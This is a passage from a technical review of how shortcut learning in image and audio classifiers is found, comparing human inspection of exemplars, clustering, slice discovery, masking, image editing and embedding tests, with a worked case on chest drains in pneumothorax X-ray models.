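Sorting the exemplars makes a cue easier to spot than adding a few extra ones does. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, so a cue in 15% of them appears in nearly 200. If a component of the network responds to the cue, the photographs that activate it most will come largely from those 200. Even if only 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contain the cue, there is a 94% chance that at least three of five drawn from them will show it, compared with 2.7% for five drawn at random from the whole class.

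The drawback is that someone must inspect a separate ranking for every component, and most of those rankings show nothing wrong. The top five images also don't show how common the cue is, since all five could contain a feeder whether 15% or 90% of the class does. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) addresses this by sorting all the images of a class by the strength of the suspected cue and comparing the model's accuracy at the two ends.

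Clustering the images is another way to concentrate a cue. A program groups pictures that the network represents similarly and shows several from each group in a row, so pictures with feeders may fill a row of their own. If the program showed only one picture per group, the auditor would again see one feeder among many other things.

Clustering can also select which prototypes a person should inspect. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues looked for PIP-Net prototypes that mix two concepts, such as a bird's head and its wing. Their program links patches with similar internal representations, finds groups in which every patch is similar to every other, and selects the prototypes whose groups differ most. A person then labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else, and the program splits the prototype in two.

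They tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three collections of pictures. Everyone saw ten preselected prototypes.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on the labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Average time | 6 min 9 s | 9 min 45 s | 7 min 58 s |
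| Average number of decisions | 120 | 113 | 95 |

The high figures in the first row suggest that the program picks out prototypes that people also find inconsistent. But participants saw only preselected prototypes, so we don't know how many they would have called inconsistent in a random sample. Nobody was looking for shortcuts here, but the method could help find them, because a prototype that mixes a head with a branch might otherwise pass as a prototype of the head. It wouldn't help with a square or a feeder that has a consistent prototype of its own.

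### How long a full review takes

Chen and colleagues, whose program flags shortcuts automatically, say that human inspection doesn't scale. Whether it does depends on how carefully a person has to look. In the last study, participants took about 3 seconds per decision but 37 seconds per bird prototype, because they labelled individual patches and judged the result of the split. The Proto-RSet participants needed 1.3 seconds per prototype, and the person who screened ImageNet needed about 4.5 seconds per component.

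The table applies these three speeds to the 1,509 bird prototypes, to the 10,000 components that Neuhaus and colleagues showed their labeller, and to all 128,000 components for which they synthesised images.

| Time per item | 1,509 items | 10,000 items | 128,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 seconds (known cue) | 34 minutes | 4 hours | 48 hours |
| 4.5 seconds (ImageNet screening) | 1.9 hours | 12.5 hours | 160 hours |
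| 37 seconds (labelling each patch) | 15 hours | 103 hours | 1,300 hours |

A company about to release a model could manage any of the times in the first two columns. Even 160 hours is only four working weeks. At the speed of the ImageNet screening, inspecting 4,096 components of CLIP by hand would take about five hours, although *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) calls this intractable.

However, a longer search also produces more false alarms. In the bird network, only 27 of the 1,509 prototypes, fewer than 2%, were clear cases. A reviewer who wrongly flags just 2% of the other 1,482 produces about 30 false alarms, more than the number of real finds, and somebody then has to test each one. The price of a search also depends on the expertise it requires, because 12 hours of a surgeon's time cost far more than 12 hours of an online participant's.

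Training a model with fewer prototypes may reduce inspection time the most. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues' hip network used 42 prototypes as evidence for a fracture. Even at 37 seconds each, a person could inspect them all in less than half an hour.

### Convincing examples of wrong answers

An auditor who reaches the right exemplars may still misjudge them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how convincing people find explanations when the model is wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, comparing two kinds of heat map with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They used bird species and hid the names so that participants would not rely on what they already knew.

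In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the species they thought was right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The last column below covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice among four |
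|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. They did somewhat better with ProtoPNet's examples than with heat maps, but still accepted wrong predictions about as often as they rejected them. Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched patch. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, there was no significant relation either, but the reported statistics imply only about ten data points, so the test could have missed a moderate one.

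*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, grouped the prototypes by class, and hid the similarity scores, which the model adds up to make its decision. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between people and model, but Kim and colleagues simplified the display because pilot participants couldn't cope with the full one. That suggests ordinary users may struggle to take in a full ProtoPNet explanation.

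Nearest neighbours have a mixed record. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with a network's predicted label and confidence, and asked them to accept or reject the label. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The researchers had altered some of the photographs to fool the network.

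On ordinary ImageNet objects, participants who saw neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence and between 72.1% and 73.9% for those who saw heat maps. On dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, probably because three mountain dogs look very much like a Gordon setter to someone who doesn't know the breeds, whereas anyone can see that a bee-eater lacks the colours of three lorikeets.

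Seeing the neighbours made people more willing to agree with the network. On unaltered photographs of dogs, half of which the network had classified wrongly, participants accepted 73.4% of the labels when they saw neighbours and 66.7% when they did not. They recognised more of the correct labels (79.6% instead of 75.1%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (33.0% instead of 41.7%). When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the photographs by how often each kind occurs in the real collection, where most labels are correct, neighbours were the best explanation for dogs. This willingness to agree helps when the model is usually right, but it hinders anyone looking for the model's mistakes.

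Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw heat maps averaged 68.0%. The difference favours neighbours, but the groups are tiny, and expertise doesn't seem to have made neighbours more useful than they were to lay participants.

An auditor usually has the true labels, so she knows which predictions are wrong. She still has to judge whether a match makes sense, and both studies suggest that people tend to decide that it does. Choosing between explanations for several classes, as in the second task of Kim and colleagues, at least forces her to compare them.

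### Giving the exemplars to a language model

Language models don't get tired, so several researchers have used them to replace the person who looks. The most complete test so far concerns sound. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a system with four steps:

1. For each recording, a program silences different segments, measures how the classifier's output changes and keeps only the most important tenth of the recording.
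2. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what remains.
3. A language model reads each audio model's descriptions of 30 recordings per class and extracts five recurring concepts that set the class apart.
4. The system keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They compared recall, the share of recordings classified correctly, on test recordings with and without the second sound to find out which classifiers had learned it as a shortcut. They averaged the recall for the target and for all other sounds.

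| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |

The drop was statistically significant for the first four classifiers, which suggests that they had learned their shortcuts. The system clearly identified three of these shortcuts but described the fourth, the wind, only vaguely. It also correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned that shortcut.

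Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their score checks only whether the expected concept is on the list. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the list also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The "explosion" was a mislabelled burst of clapping, and the beeps were probably fragments of music that the first step had cut short. A dog's high-pitched cry was labelled "sneezing". An auditor would have to listen to the recordings to rule out these labels. The crowd noise was real and may be another, unplanned shortcut.

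Used alone, the best audio model produced all five concepts expected for the classifiers trained with second sounds, while the worst produced two. The task was easier than many natural cases because every training recording of the target contained the second sound. A sound in 15% of the recordings would appear in only four or five of the 30 descriptions and might be left off the list of five concepts.

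Similar problems arise with images. *LatentLens* (2026) uses GPT-5 to judge whether the nearest neighbours of an image region make sense as a description of it. The judge was more reliable with single words than with whole sentences, where it tended to find associations that might not exist. People also readily accept plausible matches, and a model that reviews thousands of exemplars could make this mistake many times.

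*From Weights to Concepts* uses GPT-5-mini as the judge, for a narrower task. The model rates, from 1 to 5, how strongly the words describing each of CLIP's 4,096 components (up to five per component) relate to background or location. The program then switches off every component that scores 3 or higher. This is quick, but the researchers had to name the kind of cue in advance, as with the coloured patches in the Proto-RSet study.

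Cost still limits which images such systems can check. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) sends only the training images with the most confident predictions to a vision-language model, assuming that shortcuts are easy to learn and so produce confident predictions. This selection seems sensible for a hospital tag, but it could miss a weak cue like the colour of the block animals, which mattered only in borderline pictures.

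*SPELUNKA* (2026) searches more widely. One model captions every image, another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned in the captions, and a program merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television", then tests each term for a spurious association with the answers of the model being inspected. Because the method covers the whole collection, it won't miss a cue in 15% of the images just because a sample was too small. It can still miss cues that the captions leave out, and captions are unlikely to mention a compression setting or the sharpness of an X-ray.

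A language model can also run experiments, which exemplars alone can't replace. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) summarises what the highest-scoring inputs have in common, lists several hypotheses, writes code to test all of them and revises the list based on the results. Its instructions suggest what to check, including settings, demographic differences, lighting and image quality. A false association does less harm here than in a system that only reads exemplars, because the agent must test it on the classifier before reporting it.

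## How other auditing methods compare

An auditor with limited time has to choose between examples and other tests. A naturally occurring shortcut in chest X-rays is useful for comparing them because researchers have studied it repeatedly since 2019. It arises when networks are trained to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network can score well by detecting it. Such a network recognises patients who are already being treated but misses untreated ones, who are in much more danger.

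### Chest drains and the patients without them

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, an NIH dataset. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors, noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, and then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without them, a difference not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87.

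A specialist came to suspect the problem by looking at the model's wrong answers, and the subgroup labels were used to measure it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that labelling subgroups in advance protects only against the subgroups someone thought of, and that reviewing a model's errors can easily miss a rare subgroup.

They also report that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. AUC is the share of correctly ranked pairs. If both subgroups were ranked against the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC must be the average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by subgroup size. That average would be 0.91 if 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, whereas about 60% would give the reported 0.87. In a later count on a test set from the same collection, 1,692 of 2,665 images (63%) showed drains.

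*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) also found a performance gap between drained and undrained pneumothoraces. Its networks were trained on CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, and two data science students labeled the drains. The AUC was 0.85 with 300 drained pneumothoraces in the test set, and 0.77 with 300 undrained ones and the same negative images. On images from ChestX-ray14, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66.

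A subgroup gap is weaker evidence than an intervention test. Patients with drains may also have other tubes, or lie in bed for the X-ray, and the network could be using any of these.

The nearest neighbours of the missed patients' X-rays would probably have done little to reveal this shortcut, because they would mostly be ordinary healthy X-rays, as with the diseased, untagged patient in the worked example. A better starting point is an X-ray of a patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose drain is still in place. If the network classifies it as a pneumothorax, most of its nearest neighbours should show drains.

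### A small gap from a different comparison

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

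This result is less reassuring than it looks, because Pedersen and colleagues divided both the positive and negative images by whether the patient had a drain. A network that detects only drains couldn't tell sick patients from healthy ones within either subgroup, so its AUC would be 0.5 in both and the gap would be zero. In Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' comparison, where no negative image had a drain, the same network would score 1.0 with drains and 0.5 without. An auditor therefore has to check which negative images went into each subgroup before treating a small gap as reassuring.

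The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled drains only in the pneumothorax images, so an automatic detector labelled the rest. It marked 46% of them as containing a drain, which seems high. Yet when Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye, they found drains in three that the detector had labelled "no drain".

Automatic labels take little work to produce. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent designed a drain detector that trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate. But that test set came from the same human labels, which cover only patients with pneumothorax, so the result is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy on other patients.

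### Grouping the mistakes

Slice discovery searches for the subgroup without labels for the cue. A program groups test images that the network represents similarly, then shows a person the groups where the network performs poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version on the pneumothorax images. In the group with many errors, 17% of the patients had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. A person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The same method failed on the bone X-rays of MURA, where metal hardware was about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

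In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further by grouping positive and negative images separately and ranking the groups by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. For a sick patient, the squared difference is 0.01 if the predicted probability of disease is 0.9 and 0.64 if it is 0.2, so confident mistakes count heavily.

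The method recovered the drains and suggested a possible reason why networks had detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In CheXpert, drains were more common among men without pneumothorax (23.0%) than among women without it (14.7%). When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains in the test set, the difference in AUC between the sexes was no longer significant.

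They then turned to atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, for which they had no suspected shortcut. When they looked at the best and worst groups, they noticed heart monitor cables. To check, they labelled 100 images from each of four groups.

| | Worst group: images with cables | Best group: images with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

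We would expect this pattern if the network used cables as a sign of disease. It is also a real discovery, and it needed only 400 labels because the method had already narrowed the search. Removing the cables from some images would have tested whether the network used the cables themselves or something that often appears with them, such as a hospital bed.

Other people may not do as well with the method as the researchers who built it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The students saw 20 photographs from each group and described the kind of picture on which an object detector did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy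 for that object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen mistakes. The two slice discovery programs produced equally coherent groups, but a group's coherence indicated almost nothing about whether the students' descriptions were correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a description, it was correct only 60% of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that, because the programs look for errors, they may pick the few failures from a group of pictures that the model mostly gets right. The three students who saw each group all described the same thing only a quarter of the time.

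Anyone who reads exemplars can make the same mistake. Five photographs of hummingbirds at feeders make a coherent set, but that coherence isn't evidence about the model. The students also only had to say where the detector failed, and identifying the cue behind the failure is a further step.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a different objection. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation such as noise, so groups based on internal representations may not separate images that differ in this way. I think the difficulty with shortcuts is a different one.

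A network that relies on a trace left by the scanner has to represent that trace, so the grouping may well put images that share it together. But a person looking at that group would see ordinary X-rays.

### Clustering heat maps

A program can also group images by what mattered for the prediction. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, called this spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

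1. Draw a heat map for every image of a class, using relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Connect each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the connections to estimate how many separate groups there are, then look at images from each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* has a 1 wherever two maps are connected, and *D* has each map's number of connections on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of groups with no connection between them. If four maps form two connected pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

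Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patterns in a picture. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the older classifier's heat maps fell into four groups. One group marked horses with riders, another marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two marked a photographer's source tag near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in years of research with the benchmark.

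Intervention tests confirmed the finding. After the tag was removed from an example photograph, the classifier no longer detected the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made it predict "horse". By contrast, removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction for the horse.

SpRAy also revealed that a neural network had learned to use the margins of aeroplane pictures, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so they had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes were usually plain blue. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output. This is a good reason to sort explanations before reading them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the approach to ImageNet and to coloured handwritten digits, where the maps split clearly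 into groups for models that had learned the artefact.

The tag formed two groups because it appeared in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. This suggests that clustering may work poorly for chest drains. They enter the body at various points, so the maps that mark them may not look similar enough to form a group. Clustering also can't correct a misleading map, such as one that marks a tag the model ignores.

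### Covering the lungs

An auditor who knows where the evidence should be can cover that region and check whether the network still gets the answer right. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, training networks on full images, images without the lungs and images showing only the lungs. To remove the lungs, they covered either the exact lung area or a rectangle around it, which hides more of the chest.

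Networks trained on pictures with the rectangle covered still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60. The surroundings therefore contain information about the diagnosis beyond these three facts. As with the language model that judged hypotheses without their premises, this shows that a network can use such information, but not whether a normally trained network does.

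The more telling test used networks trained on full images. For all five conditions, including pneumothorax, they did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only the exact shape of the lungs. For three conditions, they performed near or below chance on the lungs alone. Some of that failure may be because the training images didn't include lungs on a black background, but that can't explain the networks' success on X-rays without lungs.

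The results for glaucoma, an eye disease, were more encouraging. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, while those given everything except a rectangle around it had an AUC of 0.44.

Masking can itself introduce a shortcut. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of only one class, the size of the opening became a cue, and the AUC of a network trained on discs rose to 1.0. Masking is also limited for chest drains. The tube runs into the same space where the air collects, so covering that space hides both the disease and much of the drain.

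### Editing the image

Edited images come closest to an intervention test. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that edits a real chest X-ray to show a disease specified in a written prompt. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases, and the researchers dropped the other two.

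Cooke and colleagues added one disease at a time to X-rays with no abnormal findings and ran several existing models on the altered images. The models' predictions for the other diseases rose too. In the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. They conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

That conclusion needs some care because the edits also made unintended changes. Edits meant to add fluid to the lungs also produced an enlarged heart in 92% of the images, and edits for other diseases did so in 35% to 50%, so a model that reported an enlarged heart was often right. These unintended changes are a less likely explanation for the effect on unrelated findings, such as hernia after fluid was added. A useful control would be to pass an X-ray through the program without adding anything, since the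 program itself may leave traces.

Training a model on real and edited images together reduced the effect. On new NIH images, the AUC rose for all six diseases, by 0.04 to 0.14 according to the paper's table. But every edited image contained just one added disease, and the model learned to underestimate a finding when another was present.

RoentMod's user has to name the change. With counterfactual alignment, the classifier determines it. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, compress a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and move those numbers in the direction that lowers the classifier's output fastest. They stop once the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise, then turn the numbers back into a picture. They show the old and new pictures to a second classifier and compute

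relative change = change in the second classifier's output / change in the first classifier's output

A value near 1 means that the edit affected both classifiers equally, and a value near 0 means that it affected only the first.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues planted a shortcut in a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to its output. For one example face, removing the smile produced a relative change for arched eyebrows of 0.01 with the original classifier and 0.97 with the altered one. With the altered classifier, the eyebrows also visibly changed in the picture.

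The method also distinguishes a spurious correlation in the labels from a shortcut that a classifier has learned. Being male and having a big nose were correlated in the labels, but the relative change between their classifiers was low. For pointy noses and smiling, the label correlation was weak but the relative change was high. A high relative change doesn't show which classifier relies on the other's feature, however. If removing a smile changes the eyebrow score, the smile classifier may be using eyebrows, or the eyebrow classifier may be using smiles.

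The obvious test for the drain is to erase it from a treated patient's X-ray and add one to an untreated patient's. The edits would have to leave the rest of each image unchanged. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists this as one quality of a good edit. It says edits should also look like real data and, as a set, be varied enough to cover every cue the model uses, but notes that these requirements can conflict.

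### Testing the embedding

Some audits never show a person any images. They test whether a network's embeddings differ between groups of patients who have the same diagnosis. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, collect more than 20 such methods in one program. In their notation, there is a possible shortcut if

I(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0

where *E* is the embedding, *A* is an attribute such as the patient's sex, *Y* is the diagnosis and I measures how much *E* reveals about *A* once we know *Y*.

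The worked example with the hospital tag shows two problems with this measure. First, the tag and the disease always occur together in the training data, so the tag adds no information once the diagnosis is known. The measure is therefore zero, even though the network relies on the tag completely. To avoid this, the auditor needs some images with only the tag or only the disease. Second, even with such images, the measure is positive whether the tag's factor is 3 or one half, although the network with the smaller factor classifies every image correctly. A positive result shows that the embedding contains the cue, but not that the classifier uses it.

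Auditing methods can also raise false alarms. Cajas and colleagues tried 12 methods on artificial embeddings with no shortcut, and three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. On real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, another large collection, 5 of 13 methods flagged the patient's age and race. Excluding the three unreliable methods leaves 2 of 10, which is weak evidence.

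Visualizing embeddings can also miss a shortcut. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues plotted their embeddings in two dimensions, pneumothorax images with and without drains overlapped considerably, despite the clear gap in AUC.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) does not use labels for the cue. It collects images from different classes to which the model gives the same answer, and searches for directions in the embedding that could explain that answer in all of them. It then retrains the last layer to stop relying on those directions. This can in principle capture a cue that nobody could name, such as a pattern in a few pixels. But a direction is a list of numbers, and an auditor would have to interpret it by looking at exemplars, the images that lie furthest along it.

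### Typical patterns of concept use

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) combines exemplars with heat maps and clustering. Its method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), treats each neuron in a chosen layer as a concept. For every training image of a class, PCX calculates how much each concept contributed to the prediction, then fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the results. The centre of each distribution is a prototype, which represents a typical way the model recognises the class, and PCX displays the training image nearest to it.

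A new prediction can be compared with a prototype by subtraction:

difference = contributions in the new image − contributions in the prototype

In one example, the prediction for a photograph of a flamingo relied more on water and less on the colour red than the prototype did. The program flags a prediction as an outlier if its list of contributions is improbable under the whole mixture.

Both the typical and the unusual cases revealed shortcuts in ImageNet. The most characteristic concept for "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark spread across the picture. A cluster of outliers in the same class showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network had used features of the cats as evidence for the carton. The method also uncovered a concept for blur that counted towards "Windsor tie", because many training pictures of ties were low-resolution. The network therefore treated a blurred picture from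 an unrelated dataset as a typical tie.

Dreyer and colleagues were better able to identify pictures of related animals as outliers using contributions than using average neuron activity. Across three networks, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.83 with contributions and 0.56 to 0.61 with average activity.

The subtraction could help an auditor notice the missing drain. Suppose a network has one concept for the edge of the collapsed lung and another for the drain, and in a typical pneumothorax the lung edge contributes 0.2 and the drain 0.8. In an untreated patient, the lung edge might contribute 0.3 and the drain 0. The differences are then 0.1 for the lung edge and −0.8 for the drain, so the missing drain stands out most. The auditor would have to choose the pneumothorax prototype, because the network predicts "no pneumothorax" for this patient.

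She would also have to work out from example images that the second concept is a drain. PCX becomes unstable when a class has few images, and Dreyer and colleagues say that choosing concepts people can interpret is an open problem.

### Exemplars and a rival on the same shortcut

Few studies have tested exemplars and another auditing method on the same shortcut. In one that did, a blinded test by Adebayo and colleagues, no explanation led people who hadn't been warned about the shortcut to reject the model. In a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the nine student participants did best when they used exemplars and heat maps together.

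In the block-animal study by Sixt and colleagues, edited images did about as well as the grid of example pictures across all attributes, and concept explanations did worse. The grid was meant as a simple baseline. *Two4Two* (2021), which describes the study's design, explains that earlier studies had found plain examples hard to outperform.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) compares methods without human participants, using a network that had learned to rely on coloured patches in pictures of animals. For each test picture, the researchers retrieved the 75 nearest training examples at every layer and counted how many had a patch of the same colour. They also drew four kinds of heat map. For the red and blue patches, which were associated with a class, the heat maps placed nearly all the importance inside the patch. The nearest examples indicated that patch colour dominated the network's representations,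 and so did the paper's own method, which follows the groups an input falls into from layer to layer. All three methods agreed, but they only confirmed an obvious shortcut, because the researchers already knew the cue and counted it.

None of these studies compares exemplars with slice discovery, masking or embedding tests. An asterisk in the table means that no study described here tested the method against exemplars on the same shortcut, so the entry is based on separate studies or on how the method works.

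| Audit | Must someone name the cue first? | Extra labels or data | Cues people can't see | Shows causal use? | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | No, but unwarned people often miss it | None* | Can retrieve them, but not point them out | No* | About 1 to 40 seconds per item* |
| Single heat maps | No, but unwarned people often miss it | None* | Failed on blur | No | A look at each map* |
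| Subgroup labels | Yes* | Cue labels for test images* | Only if recorded* | No* | Hours of labelling* |
| Clustered heat maps | No* | None* | Sometimes* | No* | A look at each cluster* |
| Slice discovery | No* | Labelled test images, including mistakes* | May group them, but not name them* | No* | 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per slice* |
| Masking | Only the relevant region* | Outlines of that region* | Can show that one exists outside the region* | For a region, not a single cue* | Little, once outlines exist* |
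| Edited images | For prompted edits* | An image generator* | Rarely* | Yes, if nothing else changes* | A look at each pair of images* |
| Embedding tests | Usually* | Labels for the attribute* | Only if recorded, in most methods* | No* | Little, once labels exist* |
| Concept prototypes (PCX) | No* | None* | Sometimes* | Partly, by switching a concept off* | A look at each prototype and its concepts* |
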